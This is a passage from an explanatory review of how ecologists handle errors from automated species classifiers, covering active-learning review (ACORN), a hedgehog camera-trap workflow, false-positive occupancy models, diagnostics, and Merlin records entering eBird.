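H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, it is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. In the example, the site has a 74% chance of being occupied and the recording has a 66% chance of containing the species. The chance of occupancy rises to 100% if the expert hears the species and falls to 23% if not. The entropy for this site is 0.82 bits now and would average 0.26 bits after the review, so the expected gain from the review is 0.56 bits.

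Reviewing another recording from a site with a confirmed detection would bring no gain on this simple measure. The full calculation covers the occupancy of every site, how habitat affects occupancy, and how conditions such as time of day affect detection. A second recording from a confirmed site can therefore still be worth reviewing because it can add information about detection.

ACORN selects the highest-scoring replicates for review until an expert has confirmed at least one. It then selects batches of five recordings or 25 camera-days and refits the model after each batch, which takes around 12 seconds on a 16-core computer.

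**Deciding when to stop.** Haucke and colleagues found it useful to stop either when the best remaining review offers little expected gain or when new reviews barely change the estimates. Either condition has to hold for two rounds in a row. The user decides how small the gain or change must be, which means judging how much accuracy is worth another hour of an expert's time. A standard check that the model-fitting software had converged was a poor stopping rule, because a model can converge while further reviews would still change its results.

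### How well ACORN worked

The researchers tested ACORN on two datasets that people had already labelled. One contained sound recordings from 104 forest sites in eastern North America, and the researchers modelled the 50 most common bird species. The other contained pictures from iWildCam 2022, a worldwide camera-trap collection, and covered its 25 most common species. The program simulated a review by revealing an existing label. The researchers compared each result with that of a standard occupancy model fitted to all the labels.

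The table gives the median number of reviews per bird species needed to come close to that full result. All three methods used the same model and scores, so they differ only in how they chose recordings.

| Result | Random | Highest score | ACORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy agreement of at least 0.90 | 305 | 130 | 35 |
| Correlation of at least 0.90 between site rankings | 100 | 25 | 15 |
| Same conclusions about habitat and occupancy | 400 | 175 | 60 |
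| Same conclusions about conditions and detection | 165 | 35 | 45 |

An agreement of 0.90 means that the occupancy probabilities of individual sites differed from the full result by an average of ten percentage points. ACORN probably reached this level sooner because more of its recordings came from sites that nobody had reviewed before (58% over the first 100 reviews, compared with 41% for highest-score review).

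Highest-score review did better than ACORN on one measure, the conclusions about detection, and largely caught up on the others as reviews increased. Averaged over all four measures, ACORN's lead for birds was 4.8 percentage points during the first 100 reviews but 1.1 points over the whole process. A team with time for several hundred reviews per species would gain little from the more complicated method.

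For camera traps, ACORN needed a median of 50 reviews to reach an occupancy agreement of 0.95, compared with 125 for highest-score review. It needed no reviews to reach the same conclusions about habitat, but this is weaker evidence because two models were also counted as agreeing when both were uncertain whether a habitat effect was positive or negative. This may have happened often, given a median of only 42 sites per species.

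Reviewing 60 ten-minute recordings takes ten hours, compared with 217 hours for the full set, but those ten hours cover only one species. ACORN selects recordings separately for each species, whereas an expert who listens to the full set once can note all the birds. Reviewing 22 species could therefore take as long as listening to the full set, unless ACORN selects many of the same recordings for different species.

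Listening only to the top-scoring five seconds of each recording would cut listening time about 120-fold, but it wrongly counts a recording as a non-detection when the bird is heard only outside those five seconds. Even after a reviewer checked all 1,302 recordings this way, average agreement with the full result was 0.895, compared with 0.996 when the reviewer heard the entire recordings. For camera traps, checking only the top picture made little difference, probably because the classifier was more accurate.

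The tests left out very rare species, which are difficult to model even with complete labels. The least common bird tested occurred in 20 recordings. For a species that occurs in only one or two, ACORN might never get past its first stage, in which it selects the highest scores. The simulated reviewer also never got tired and always agreed with the existing labels.

### A semi-automated workflow for hedgehogs

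Hitchcock and colleagues designed a review process for Hedgehog Watch, a Chester Zoo project in which members of the public put camera traps in their gardens. Privacy rules prevented the team from asking online volunteers to identify the animals. The process has three steps:

1. MegaDetector removes the blank pictures, using a low threshold so that it discards few animals.
2. A classifier for British mammals from the Conservation AI platform names the species, using a high threshold so that few names are wrong.
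3. People review the pictures that MegaDetector was unsure about, the species labels below the threshold, and every picture in which the second program found no animal.

The last group mattered most. The researchers tested the species classifier on 177 records of hedgehogs, 49 of foxes and eight of badgers. At a threshold of 0.85, it found only 15% of the hedgehogs. After the team retrained it with another 2,341 pictures, it found 38%, and most of those it missed were in pictures it treated as blank. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 raised the share found to only 44%. Without the third step, the survey would have lost most of its hedgehog records.

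The process also leaves species labels above the threshold unreviewed. All the hedgehog and fox labels in the test were correct, but all 234 records were of hedgehogs, foxes or badgers, so the test apparently contained no cats or rats that the classifier could have mistaken for a hedgehog. Seven of the eight badger labels were correct, but eight is too few to show whether the classifier is reliable for badgers. Badgers were rare in these gardens, so people could check every badger label quickly.

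Hitchcock and colleagues proposed the workflow based on these results but did not test it from start to finish. The classifier would take about 38 hours to process all 850,870 pictures, compared with 756 hours for a person. The time for the combined process is unknown because it depends on how many pictures reach the third step.

Conservation AI closed its public service in 2025, and its developers rebuilt it as Trap Tracker. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a new, freely available model for British wildlife with a recall of 96.5%. That figure comes from pictures from the same group of sites and cameras that supplied the training data, so a hedgehog project would still need to test the model in its own gardens before reducing manual review.

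### When the reviewer is wrong

A reviewer's mistake can do more damage than a classifier's, because the standard occupancy model treats a confirmed detection as certain. If a reviewer checks ten false clips at each of 70 empty sites and wrongly accepts 1% of the clips, about seven sites (10%, from 1 − 0.99¹⁰) will appear occupied. Classifier-guided listening makes such mistakes more likely, since the highest-scoring clips at an empty site are often the sounds most like the species.

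If the reviewer marks a clip "uncertain", the team should therefore treat it as unconfirmed.

Most studies of active learning treat the expert's label as correct, according to McEwen and colleagues, but classifier scores can help expose mistakes in those labels. Haucke and colleagues found pictures labelled by people as zebras that had very high classifier scores for impala or Günther's dik-dik, a small antelope. When they looked at the pictures, the labels were obviously wrong.

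Experts can also disagree. The two wildlife researchers who labelled the hedgehog test pictures gave matching answers, but hedgehogs, foxes and badgers are easy to tell apart. Their agreement gives little idea of how often two experts would disagree about a faint call. In the frog surveys, error rates differed widely between observers, so a team should not assume that all its reviewers are equally reliable.

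Another risk is anchoring, in which reviewers rely too much on the classifier's suggestion. McEwen and colleagues describe showing experts tentative machine labels to save time, but this is less useful if it leads the experts to repeat the classifier's mistakes. Even when the score is hidden, as in validation, someone reviewing a single species knows which name the classifier proposed. The team can measure the effect by mixing in clips known not to contain the species. If the reviewer accepts three out of 50 of these clips, the confirmed detections need another check.

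Tired reviewers probably make more mistakes too. Hitchcock and colleagues mention lapses in concentration but did not measure them. Their estimate of 95 working days comes from a ten-minute test at 3.2 seconds per picture, a pace few people could keep up for months. Giving reviewers some of the same clips again on a later day would show whether their answers have changed.

Having two people review everything doubles the work. If two reviewers each wrongly accept 1% of false clips and their errors are independent, both will accept one false clip in 10,000. In practice, the same misleading sound may fool them both. Requiring both to accept a clip also loses real detections. If each reviewer recognises 90% of the real calls, both will recognise about 81%.

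In the study by Lonsinger and colleagues, one reviewer was enough once a classifier had removed the blank pictures. For species that are harder to identify, a second expert could check only the clips that settle a site's status. In the example with 100 sites, that means about 30 clips instead of 291. If the experts disagree about a clip, they can often move on to the next-best one from the same site, since an occupied site has about nine detections.

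## Fitting occupancy models that allow for false positives

A team can review its detections and use the standard occupancy model, or leave some false detections in the data and fit a model that allows for them. The second option can save a lot of listening, but the pattern of detections is not enough on its own to separate true detections from false ones, so every false-positive occupancy model also needs either an extra assumption or some checked data.

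### The simplest model has two solutions

Royle and Link's model changes only the second layer of the standard one:

yᵢⱼ ~ Bernoulli(zᵢp₁₁ + (1 − zᵢ)p₁₀)

Here p₁₁ is the chance of a detection on one day at an occupied site, and p₁₀ (f in earlier examples) is the chance at an empty site. Statisticians call this a mixture model because it treats the surveyed sites as a mixture of two kinds with different detection rates.

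Suppose that a species occupies 30% of sites, p₁₁ is 40% and p₁₀ is 5%. Five days at one recorder read 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The probability that a site is occupied and produces this history is

0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0104

and the probability that it is empty and produces the same history is

0.7 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0015

The numbers add up to 0.0119, and the first is 87% of that total, so this site has an 87% chance of being occupied. The chance would be 99% with three detections, 35% with one, and 4% with none.

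In a real survey the three probabilities are unknown, so the software looks for the values that make the histories from all the sites most likely. Two sets of values fit equally well. If occupancy is 70%, p₁₁ is 5% and p₁₀ is 40%, the two lines of arithmetic above change places and the total is still 0.0119. The same happens with every possible history, so more data cannot show which set is right, and statisticians call the model "not identifiable". The species may live at 30% of sites and be fairly easy to detect, or it may live at 70% of sites and hardly ever be detected there, with most detections being mistakes from sites where it is absent.

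The usual remedy is to assume that p₁₁ is greater than p₁₀, meaning that the classifier reports the species more often at occupied sites than at unoccupied ones. This is reasonable for most species, but it can fail for a quiet bird that the classifier confuses with a louder species. If the classifier detects the bird on 10% of days at occupied sites and falsely reports it on 20% of days at unoccupied sites, the assumption leads to the wrong solution, and the resulting map shows the bird as present where it is absent.

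The mixture model can also underestimate occupancy when some occupied sites have far fewer detections than others. In an earlier example, a species lived at 60 of 100 sites but was hard to detect at half of them, and the standard model estimated 38 occupied sites after five days. The mixture model would estimate about 31, because it treats the occasional detections at the difficult sites as false positives. If the team knows why detection is harder there, it can add the cause, such as forest cover, to the equation for p₁₁.

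### Adding confirmed detections

Confirmed detections show which of the two groups of sites is occupied. In 2011, David Miller and colleagues published two ways to use these detections, and Katsis and colleagues later tested both.

The multi-state model codes each day as 0 for no detection, 1 for an unconfirmed detection or 2 for a confirmed one. In the table, b is the probability that a detection at an occupied site is confirmed.

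| Entry | Probability at an occupied site | Probability at an empty site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − p₁₁ | 1 − p₁₀ |
| 1 | p₁₁(1 − b) | p₁₀ |
| 2 | p₁₁b | 0 |

If an expert confirms the last detection in the worked example, the history becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 2. That history is impossible at an empty site, so the probability that the site is occupied rises from 87% to 100%.

The multi-method model instead treats the expert's results as a separate survey without false positives:

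wᵢⱼ ~ Bernoulli(zᵢr)

Here w is 1 if the expert found the species, and r is the probability that the expert finds it at an occupied site. The classifier's detections still follow the mixture equation, and both sets of data share the same z. Clement and colleagues used this design for bats, with net captures as the reliable method and sound recorders as the unreliable one.

Balantic and Donovan tested a multi-state model on simulated surveys of 100 sites over two seasons. The model could estimate occupancy, colonisation and extinction with little bias given a small amount of manual confirmation, even when the classifier's scores did not separate real calls from false alarms at all.

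However, some ways of turning individual detections into daily entries gave unreliable results. Balantic and Donovan assumed that the classifier gives the probability q that each detection is correct, and calculated the chance that at least one detection that day was correct:

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)…

In their example, detections with probabilities of 0.56, 0.88 and 0.71 give a combined probability of 98%, so with a threshold of 95%, that day counts as a detection. Probabilities of 0.15, 0.04 and 0.11 combine to only 27%, so that day gets a 0. The formula works only if the scores are calibrated and the errors are independent. Ten clips of the same look-alike species, each scored at 0.3, would combine to 97% and pass the threshold.

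### Measuring the false positive rate directly

A team can also estimate p₁₀ from recordings that are known not to contain the species. If the classifier reports the species on x of n such days, then

x ~ Binomial(n, p₁₀)

and the occupancy model can use this equation alongside the survey data. Ten false reports in 200 days would suggest a p₁₀ of about 5%. Ecologists often call these recordings calibration data, although the aim is to measure error rates and not to convert scores into probabilities. The estimate is useful only if the recordings have the same noise and similar-sounding species as the survey. Banner, Irvine and colleagues (2018), in *Improving geographically extensive acoustic survey designs for modeling species occurrence*, warn that the call libraries used to build bat software do not always come from realistic conditions.

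They recommend checking some of the survey's own nights. Bat recorders store ultrasonic calls, and the software often confuses species because their calls overlap. Let s₁ be the chance that a night at an occupied site includes at least one correct detection, and s₀ the chance that a night at any site includes at least one false one. Then

p₁₁ = s₁ + s₀ − s₁s₀ and p₁₀ = s₀

If the software correctly detects the species on 60% of nights at occupied sites (s₁) and produces false positives on 10% of nights (s₀), it reports the species on 64% of nights at occupied sites. An expert who checks all of a night's detections can say whether they were all correct, all false or a mixture, which lets the model estimate s₁ and s₀ separately. Unchecked nights enter the model only as a detection or no detection. The model can also let both probabilities vary with conditions such as vegetation around the microphone,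 which helps when false positives are more common in one habitat than another.

Banner and colleagues simulated surveys of 84 sites with four nights each, using values from bat recordings in Oregon. When an expert checked every night, their model, which allows for false positives, gave almost the same occupancy estimates as removing the errors and fitting the standard model. Estimates that ignored the errors were consistently too high. Their model still gave reasonable results with half as much checking. Checking more sites improved the estimates more than checking more nights at the same sites, but the model often failed to produce estimates if the expert checked only one night per site or only a quarter of the sites.

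The expert also has to choose recordings differently. Many bat teams start with the clearest calls and stop after three to five convincing ones. This works for the standard model, which needs only a confirmed presence, but it gives a misleading estimate of s₀ because the expert stops before finding all the mistakes. Banner and colleagues recommend checking every detection from a night, or a random sample of them. A team should therefore choose its model before anyone starts reviewing.

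### Using counts and scores

Fifty detections in a day are often better evidence than one, so a count model uses the number of detections:

yᵢⱼ ~ Poisson(λzᵢ + ω)

λ is the average number of correct detections per day at an occupied site, and ω is the average number of false detections per day at any site. If λ is 6 and ω is 0.5, a day with five detections is about 900 times as likely at an occupied site as at an empty one.

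The Poisson distribution assumes that detections arrive independently at a steady rate, so if an insect next to one microphone sets off 40 false detections in a night, the model will treat that night as very strong evidence that the species is there. Banner and colleagues chose a simpler model partly to avoid specifying a distribution for nightly bat activity.

Continuous-score models go further and use the confidence scores without a threshold. Like ACORN, they describe the scores with two overlapping bell curves:

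x ~ Normal(μ₁, σ₁) for clips with the species

x ~ Normal(μ₀, σ₀) for clips without it

At an empty site, every score comes from the distribution for clips without the species. At an occupied site, a share θ of the clips contain the species, so the scores are a mixture of that distribution and the one for clips with the species.

For the howler monkey classifier, Katsis and colleagues found an average score of 2.6 for clips with monkeys and −2.2 for clips without them, with standard deviations of 2.3 and 1.1. The scores are on a log-odds scale, so they can be negative. A score of 2 is then almost 700 times as likely in a clip with monkeys as in one without, while a score of 0 is less than twice as likely. Because the curve for clips with monkeys is wider, it is higher than the other curve for scores below about −7, so the model would wrongly count an exceptionally low score as evidence of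 a monkey.

### When one species' false positive is another species' call

The models so far treat false positives as if they came from nowhere in particular. In a bat survey, most come from other bats, and the software's output for those species helps to show where mistakes are likely. Wilson Wright and colleagues published a model in 2020 that uses this information. The number of recordings that get the label of species m on one night is

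cₘ ~ Poisson(Σₖ zₖλₖθₖₘ)

For each species k, zₖ indicates whether it occupies the site, and λₖ is the average number of recordings it produces there per night. θₖₘ is the probability that the software labels a recording of species k as m. These probabilities form a confusion matrix with a row for each true species and a column for each label. The formula adds up the recordings labeled m from every species present.

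In *Coupling validation effort with in situ bioacoustic data improves estimating relative activity* (2022), Stratton, Irvine and colleagues fitted this model to recordings of 17 bat species from 55 sites in British Columbia. The software labelled about 13% of big brown bat recordings as hoary bats. If big brown bats produce 20 recordings a night at a site without hoary bats, the software will report an average of 2.6 hoary bat recordings a night, and at least one on 92% of nights. A single-species model with the same p₁₀ at every site would probably classify the site as occupied by hoary bats. The multi-species model can attribute these recordings to big brown bats instead.

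The columns of the matrix can also represent labels other than species, such as "unidentified woodpecker" in *Accounting for Misclassification in Multispecies Distribution Models* (Adjei, O'Hara and colleagues, 2022). Such columns could also be useful for SpeciesNet's broader categories.

### Checking the survey's own recordings or using separate data

Multi-species models have the same identifiability problem as single-species ones. *A Unified Bayesian Framework for Modeling Measurement Error in Multinomial Data*, by Koslovsky, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), lists three common remedies: checking part of the survey, using separate calibration data, and using informative priors. A prior describes which values are plausible before the analysis begins, for example that the software is probably right about 90% of the time.

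Stratton and colleagues compared three ways to fit these models in 100 simulated surveys of 100 sites: checking two of each site's eight nights, using separate calibration data, and using priors alone. All three gave similar occupancy estimates for nearly every species, but they differed in their estimates of activity, the average number of recordings per night at an occupied site. Checking two nights per site gave uncertainty intervals for activity 18% narrower than calibration data did, and 36% narrower than priors alone did. With priors alone, the activity estimates were biased for some species, and the model failed to reach a stable answer for 32 of the 100 surveys.

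Occupancy was probably easy to estimate because the software was right more than 80% of the time for every species, so a few detections were enough to show that a bat was present. A less accurate classifier could produce a larger difference. The simulated calibration data also had the same error rates as the survey, which is a favorable assumption because real calibration recordings often come from quieter places or from closer to the bats.

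An expert had already checked every labelled recording in the real survey, so the researchers could hide some of the expert's results from the model and see how much checking it needed. They tested each amount of checking three times, with a different random selection each time.

| Sites with checked nights | Share of nights checked at those sites | Recordings checked (average) | Failed fits out of 3 |
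|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75% | 53,387 | 0 |
| All | 50% | 34,211 | 0 |
| All | 25% | 19,520 | 1 |
| 75% | 75% | 42,985 | 1 |
| 75% | 50% | 24,877 | 2 |
| 75% | 25% | 14,675 | 3 |
| 50% | 75% | 28,829 | 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 18,010 | 3 |
| 50% | 25% | 10,350 | 3 |

The model usually worked with about 19,500 checked recordings from all the sites, but did not work with nearly 29,000 from half of them. Spreading the checking over more sites also helped in the simulations by Banner and colleagues. Once the model worked, checking more recordings made little difference to the occupancy and activity estimates.

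The least active species caused most of the failures. In every failed fit, the expert had checked fewer than 800 recordings for these species. Stratton and colleagues suggest setting a quota for each species instead of choosing whole nights at random. This could save a lot of work, but their model would need changes to use partly checked nights.

Informative priors may still be the only choice if no reliable identifications exist. In simulations, Monchy (2025), *Using informative priors to account for identifiability issues in occupancy models*, found that a prior based on knowledge of the classifier's accuracy reduced bias compared with a default prior. However, such a prior requires an estimate of that accuracy, and published estimates often do not apply to a new place.

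### Comparing the models on howler monkeys

Katsis and colleagues compared these methods most directly in their survey of Yucatán black howler monkeys, where extensive checking had confirmed the species at 55% of sites. The recorders were meant to detect hunters' gunshots, but howls also triggered them. The researchers analysed 28 days of dawn recordings from each site.

The table compares the false-positive models with the standard model, which was fitted after classifier-guided listening. "Top ten" means the highest-scoring clip from each of ten days. Models that needed a threshold used 0.77.

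| Model | Checked clips per site | Estimated occupancy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Top ten | 57% | 39–73% |
| Mixture (Royle and Link) | None | 56% | 42–69% |
| Multi-method | Top ten | 58% | 45–71% |
| Multi-state | Top ten | 68% | 52–81% |
| Detection counts | None | 30% | 19–42% |
| Continuous scores (Rhinehart) | None | 72% | 60–83% |
| Continuous scores (Rhinehart) | Ten random | 61% | 48–73% |
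| Continuous scores (Rhinehart) | Top ten | 53% | 39–66% |
| Continuous scores (Kéry and Royle) | None | 91% | 82–97% |

The simple mixture model did as well as the standard model without using any checked clips from the sites. Its interval was also narrower, probably because it used all 28 days instead of ten. However, the team had used labelled clips to choose a threshold with 92% precision and 85% recall, so the result still depended on some checking.

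A correct false-positive model should give the same occupancy at any threshold, since lowering the threshold only raises p₁₀. But the mixture model's estimates were within 14 percentage points of confirmed occupancy at thresholds above 0.25 and up to 45 points away below that. The multi-method and multi-state models also became unreliable at low thresholds. The count model was more stable, but its estimates were too low at every threshold except the lowest. The standard model with reviewed detections gave steady estimates at thresholds up to 0.99.

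Most models gave better estimates when the researchers checked the ten highest-scoring clips than when they checked ten random clips, which seldom contained a monkey. At a threshold of 0.01, the multi-state model estimated an occupancy of 97% with the highest-scoring clips and 16% with the random ones. The researchers suggest that checking mainly high-scoring clips can bias the model's estimate of the false positive rate. The low threshold also made the comparison unusually difficult.

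When the team used only one clip from every 10 or 30 minutes, choosing the highest-scoring clip gave better results than choosing the first.

The count model and Kéry and Royle's score model often failed to converge, and neither could reliably use the checked clips. Both were also slow to fit, though the slowest took only 35 minutes.

Katsis and colleagues concluded that classifier-guided listening with the standard model was the most practical method, because nobody could have known in advance which settings would make the false-positive models accurate. Two of them, Tessa Rhinehart and Justin Kitzes, had helped develop one of the score models in the comparison, so they had no obvious reason to favour the standard model.

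The survey suited the standard model, however, because howls carry for more than a kilometre, the classifier was good, and a person can recognise a howler monkey with little risk of error. If most of the top-scoring clips had been false, reviewers would have needed far more time. The confirmed figure of 55% also came partly from checking the same high-scoring clips, so it was not a fully independent test. If the classifier missed monkeys at some sites, the checking could have missed them too.

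### Evidence in favour of error models

Two recent studies found clear advantages in modelling the errors, but neither compared an error model with the standard model fitted to reviewed detections.

Ogawa and colleagues developed a model that uses only the classifier's output. It takes the highest confidence score from each hour at each site and also allows for false positives at occupied sites:

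yᵢⱼ ~ Bernoulli(zᵢpᵢⱼ + (1 − zᵢpᵢⱼ)wᵢⱼ)

If the classifier does not detect the species itself, w says whether another sound causes a false detection. With q as the probability of such an error, the chance that a detection is correct, before considering its score, is

ψp / (ψp + (1 − ψp)q)

If occupancy is 40%, the detection probability is 50% and the false-positive probability (q) is 10%, a detection has a 71% chance of being correct before its score is considered. The model then updates that probability by comparing the score with two bell curves, one for correct detections and one for false positives.

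In simulations of 50 sites with 20 hours each, the new model's 95% intervals contained the true occupancy probability 84–94% of the time in three of four scenarios. The standard model's intervals contained it less than 5% of the time. In the fourth scenario, where false positives were rare and had clearly lower scores, the new model's intervals contained the true value only 45% of the time. The new model also failed to reach a stable answer in 10–30% of the simulations. The standard model used unreviewed detections above a threshold, so the results show the danger of ignoring errors, not a weakness of classifier-guided listening.

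Ogawa and colleagues also fitted the models to BirdNET detections of five farmland birds at 49 sites in Saxony, Germany. Only the new model fitted the data acceptably for all five species, but it was no better than the others at predicting where ornithologists on foot saw or heard the birds. The models produced quite different skylark maps, and the researchers could not tell from the data which was right. They say the next step is a comparison with expert-reviewed recordings.

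Cohen and colleagues combined human labels and classifier scores to study the health of white-tailed deer in North Carolina. Their model estimates body condition rather than occupancy. It rates each deer from 1 (very thin) to 5 (plump), using the classifier's confidence in each rating. The human labels help to show how these confidences relate to the deer's true condition. The model also estimates how often each person makes mistakes, whereas most occupancy models treat a reviewer's label as certain.

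In simulations, this model detected real links between body condition and the environment 96–100% of the time. A simpler analysis that kept only classifier labels with at least 99% confidence detected them 60–83% of the time. Most of the benefit came from keeping all the confidence scores, since the model did nearly as well without any human labels. In the real data, a simpler model that discarded low-confidence results lost 30% of the picture sequences and missed the link between healthy deer and green, open land.

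The deer study gives good reason to keep low scores, but it provides little evidence about false records of a species, because people had identified the deer before the analysis began. Cohen and colleagues leave occupancy to future work. They expect human labels to be more useful there, because classifiers confuse closely related species more often than distant ones.

### Signs that a model has failed

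The clearest warning is an occupancy estimate that changes with the starting values. If the estimate is 30% from one starting point and 70% from another, the software has probably found the two mirror solutions. A team should therefore fit the model from several starting points and check that p₁₁ is greater than p₁₀ each time.

Bayesian software makes this easier because it usually runs several searches, called chains, at once. The Gelman–Rubin statistic compares the differences between chains with the variation within each one. A value close to 1 means that the chains agree, and researchers commonly accept values below 1.1. Agreement between chains does not show that the answer is right. Kéry and Royle's model estimated 91% for the howler monkeys, with a narrow interval that excluded the confirmed figure of 55%.

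Very wide intervals are another warning sign. Banner and colleagues rejected any fit in which the interval for a probability was wider than 70 percentage points, because an interval that wide contains almost no information. An occupancy estimate at or near 0% or 100% is also suspect unless the species is known to be absent or present everywhere.

The team should then compare the model's estimates with what the team already knows about the sites. If validation found false detections on about 2% of days at empty sites but the model estimates 20%, the model is probably counting real detections as false. Low predicted occupancy at several sites where animals were confirmed suggests the same problem. For models that use continuous scores, a plot of the scores can show whether bell curves fit them reasonably well. In Saxony, many whitethroat scores were between 0.9 and 1.0, which did not suit the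 curves and may explain the poor predictions.

A goodness-of-fit test simulates new data from the fitted model and checks whether they resemble the real data. Ogawa and colleagues accepted a model if between 5% and 95% of the simulated data sets were further from the model's expectations than the real one. Even a model that passes can confuse two species. The tree sparrow model, for example, passed the test but predicted poorly. BirdNET's scores for tree sparrows tended to rise with its scores for house sparrows, which sound similar.

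Comparing estimates from several thresholds is a useful test here too. If estimated occupancy rises from, say, 40% to 70% as the threshold falls, the model is not accounting properly for the extra false positives.

### Choosing a model

For a single species that people can identify with confidence, the standard model with classifier-guided listening is the best starting point. It is easy to fit, needs only a few checked clips per site, and gives results that depend little on the threshold. A trial at 10 or 20 sites will show whether it is practical. If the few highest-scoring clips usually include a real call on days when the species is present, there is little reason to use a more complicated model.

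A false-positive model is worth fitting if the highest-scoring clips are mostly false positives, or if there are too many sites, species or years to review. The team should check all the detections, or a random sample of them, from at least two days per site at as many sites as possible. If most of the errors come from a few species that the classifier also reports, a multi-species model can use that information, but it may need hundreds of checked recordings of the rarest species.

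When none of the survey data have been checked, a false-positive model can show how much the occupancy estimate might change if some detections are wrong. It should not be the only basis for a decision, because the data provide no way to confirm that the model has separated true detections from false ones.

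## What happens when automated identifications enter citizen-science databases

A research team can check its own detections or fit a model that accounts for the remaining errors. People who download records from a public database have fewer options, because they often have no recording to check and may not know that software identified the species. The largest such database for birds is eBird, which the Cornell Lab of Ornithology launched in 2002. It contains more than two billion observations, which researchers use to study ranges, migration and population trends. Cornell also develops the Merlin app, and many of Merlin's identifications end up in eBird.

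### From a Merlin suggestion to an eBird record

Suppose a birdwatcher in Maryland records a singing bird in May, and Merlin suggests a Philadelphia Vireo, an uncommon migrant whose song is very similar to the more common Red-eyed Vireo's.

eBird tells users to verify each of Merlin's suggestions independently before reporting it. They should find the sound in the spectrogram, compare it with Merlin's example recordings, consider whether the range, season and habitat fit, and see the bird if possible. Anyone still unsure should leave the species off the list. eBird also asks users to attach the recording and to note the point in the recording where any rare bird calls.

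This is hard for beginners, who often use Merlin because they can't recognise the song themselves. Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* reports that even experienced birders have trouble telling the two vireos apart by ear. The songs differ partly in cadence, which takes time to hear, and Merlin analysed sound in three-second pieces when the article appeared.

If the birdwatcher reports the vireo, the record goes through a filter. *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, a preprint by Streby, Anonymous and colleagues that is very critical of eBird, describes the process. The filter compares the species with a list of those expected at that place in that week and sets a maximum number of birds. A record of an expected species enters the database immediately. If the species is unexpected, the user must add a note, and the record goes to a volunteer reviewer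 who knows the region's birds. The reviewer can accept it, reject it or email the user for more information. Reviewers can also reject expected records but seldom do.

A Cornell researcher cited in the preprint says about 94% of submissions are expected, so people review only a small share of the database. Tim Carney, who reviews records for several Maryland counties, told Audubon that he used to have to request more documentation for up to 50 reports in a typical migration season. His workload then grew dramatically, which he attributes to people relying on Merlin.

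eBird's advice to Wisconsin birdwatchers about Merlin states that "Merlin IDed it" is not a valid comment on a flagged record. Writing that Merlin identified the bird 20 times does not help either, because a sound that fools the app once can fool it repeatedly.

Some organised surveys have similar rules. The Ontario Breeding Bird Atlas accepts only birds that the observer can verify independently (*Merlin Sound ID Best Practices*, 2024). 10,000 Birds' *Ask a Birder* quotes the British Trust for Ornithology as telling its volunteers to confirm Merlin's identifications by sight or sound before recording them.

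### Why plausible mistakes get through

A range filter does not use the sound or the photograph, so it can reject reports of a species that is very unlikely to be in the area, but not an app's mistaken report of a common local bird.

According to Audubon, Merlin's errors led users to report a Little Ringed Plover, native to Europe, in Arkansas and a Plush-crested Jay, native to South America, in a Michigan backyard. Reports like these stand out, but they can still cause trouble because eBird automatically alerts other users to unusual sightings.

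Richard Gregory of the RSPB, a British conservation charity, found that Merlin identified his dachshund as a mallard. Mallards are common in Britain all year, so a report of one would probably have entered eBird without anyone checking it. Mockingbirds cause a similar problem when they imitate other local species, because Merlin often names the bird they are imitating.

Merlin's own location filter makes such errors harder for eBird to catch. According to eBird's Wisconsin advice on Merlin, the app limits its suggestions using the local bar chart, which shows how often people report each species through the year. This removes many absurd suggestions, but the wrong names that remain are mostly species that people report in the area, which eBird is likely to accept automatically. Because the two filters let through many of the same errors, passing both is not much stronger evidence of a correct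 identification than passing one.

If users submitted 1,000 of Merlin's suggestions without checking them and 86% were correct, 140 records would be wrong. If 94% of those were of expected species, about 132 would enter the database immediately and the other eight would go to a reviewer. Nobody has measured what proportion of Merlin's mistakes are of expected species, so it could be higher or lower than 94%.

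Many of those records would do little harm. A false mallard record at a lake where 50 people have reported real ones does not change the map. The most damaging errors involve species that occur regularly enough to pass the filter but are absent from most places, because each false record can add a new location to the map.

Cornell can reduce these errors by changing the app. Merlin had confused Red-eyed and Philadelphia Vireos so often that its developers had removed Philadelphia Vireo as an option by the time eBird published its advice for Wisconsin. This prevents false positives for Philadelphia Vireo, but it also means the app misses every real one and may label some of them Red-eyed Vireos.

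Drew Weber, Merlin's project manager, gave Audubon a more favourable explanation for the extra reports of Philadelphia Vireos. He said that birdwatchers had probably overlooked many of these birds in the past, and that Merlin was helping to correct this. Reports would rise whether Merlin was finding overlooked vireos or misidentifying other birds, so the number of reports cannot distinguish between the two. Experts could check by listening to a random sample of the attached recordings, provided that the songs are long enough to identify.

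### Merlin and people on the same surveys

Goodman's *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys* reports on 144 paired point counts from a forest preserve in Maine in 2023. In each pair, a person and Merlin surveyed the same place.

| | People | Merlin |
|---|---|---|
| Detections | 382 | 222 |
| Precision | 92% | 86% |
| Species that only this method identified correctly | 8 | 4 |

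People had slightly higher precision than Merlin, but the larger difference was that they made 72% more detections. If the totals in the table include the wrong identifications, people and Merlin each made about 31 mistakes, and Merlin's precision was lower because it made fewer correct detections.

Merlin reported 12 species that were not there. It also found four that the people missed, which LPO's *Intelligence artificielle à l'écoute des oiseaux* (2025) lists as Chipping Sparrow, Eastern Phoebe, Palm Warbler and Song Sparrow. People found eight species that Merlin missed, including three they identified by sight: a Barred Owl, a Cooper's Hawk and a Pine Siskin. Goodman recalls in *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in point-count surveys* that the owl stayed silent, so no sound classifier could have found it. People were also better at detecting distant birds.

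When the researchers ran Merlin on two devices at the same time, the species lists differed in 57% of the counts. They suggest that microphone quality or device position could be responsible. A difference between two phones could therefore look like a difference in species between two places, or between two years if someone buys a new phone.

The researchers recommend using Merlin as a second listener, with a person judging its suggestions. That person needs to know the local birds, as the surveyors in Maine did. The 86% precision was measured in one forest in the United States, where Merlin has had years of development. Precision may be lower in countries with fewer recordings and bird lists.

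### The plan to collect Merlin detections automatically

In July 2026 the Guardian reported that eBird would in future automatically collect people's bird detections from Merlin. Enviweb's *Birdsong data from Merlin ID app to help global biodiversity project* (2026) reproduces the beginning of the story, and Suzanne's Mom's Blog has a longer extract.

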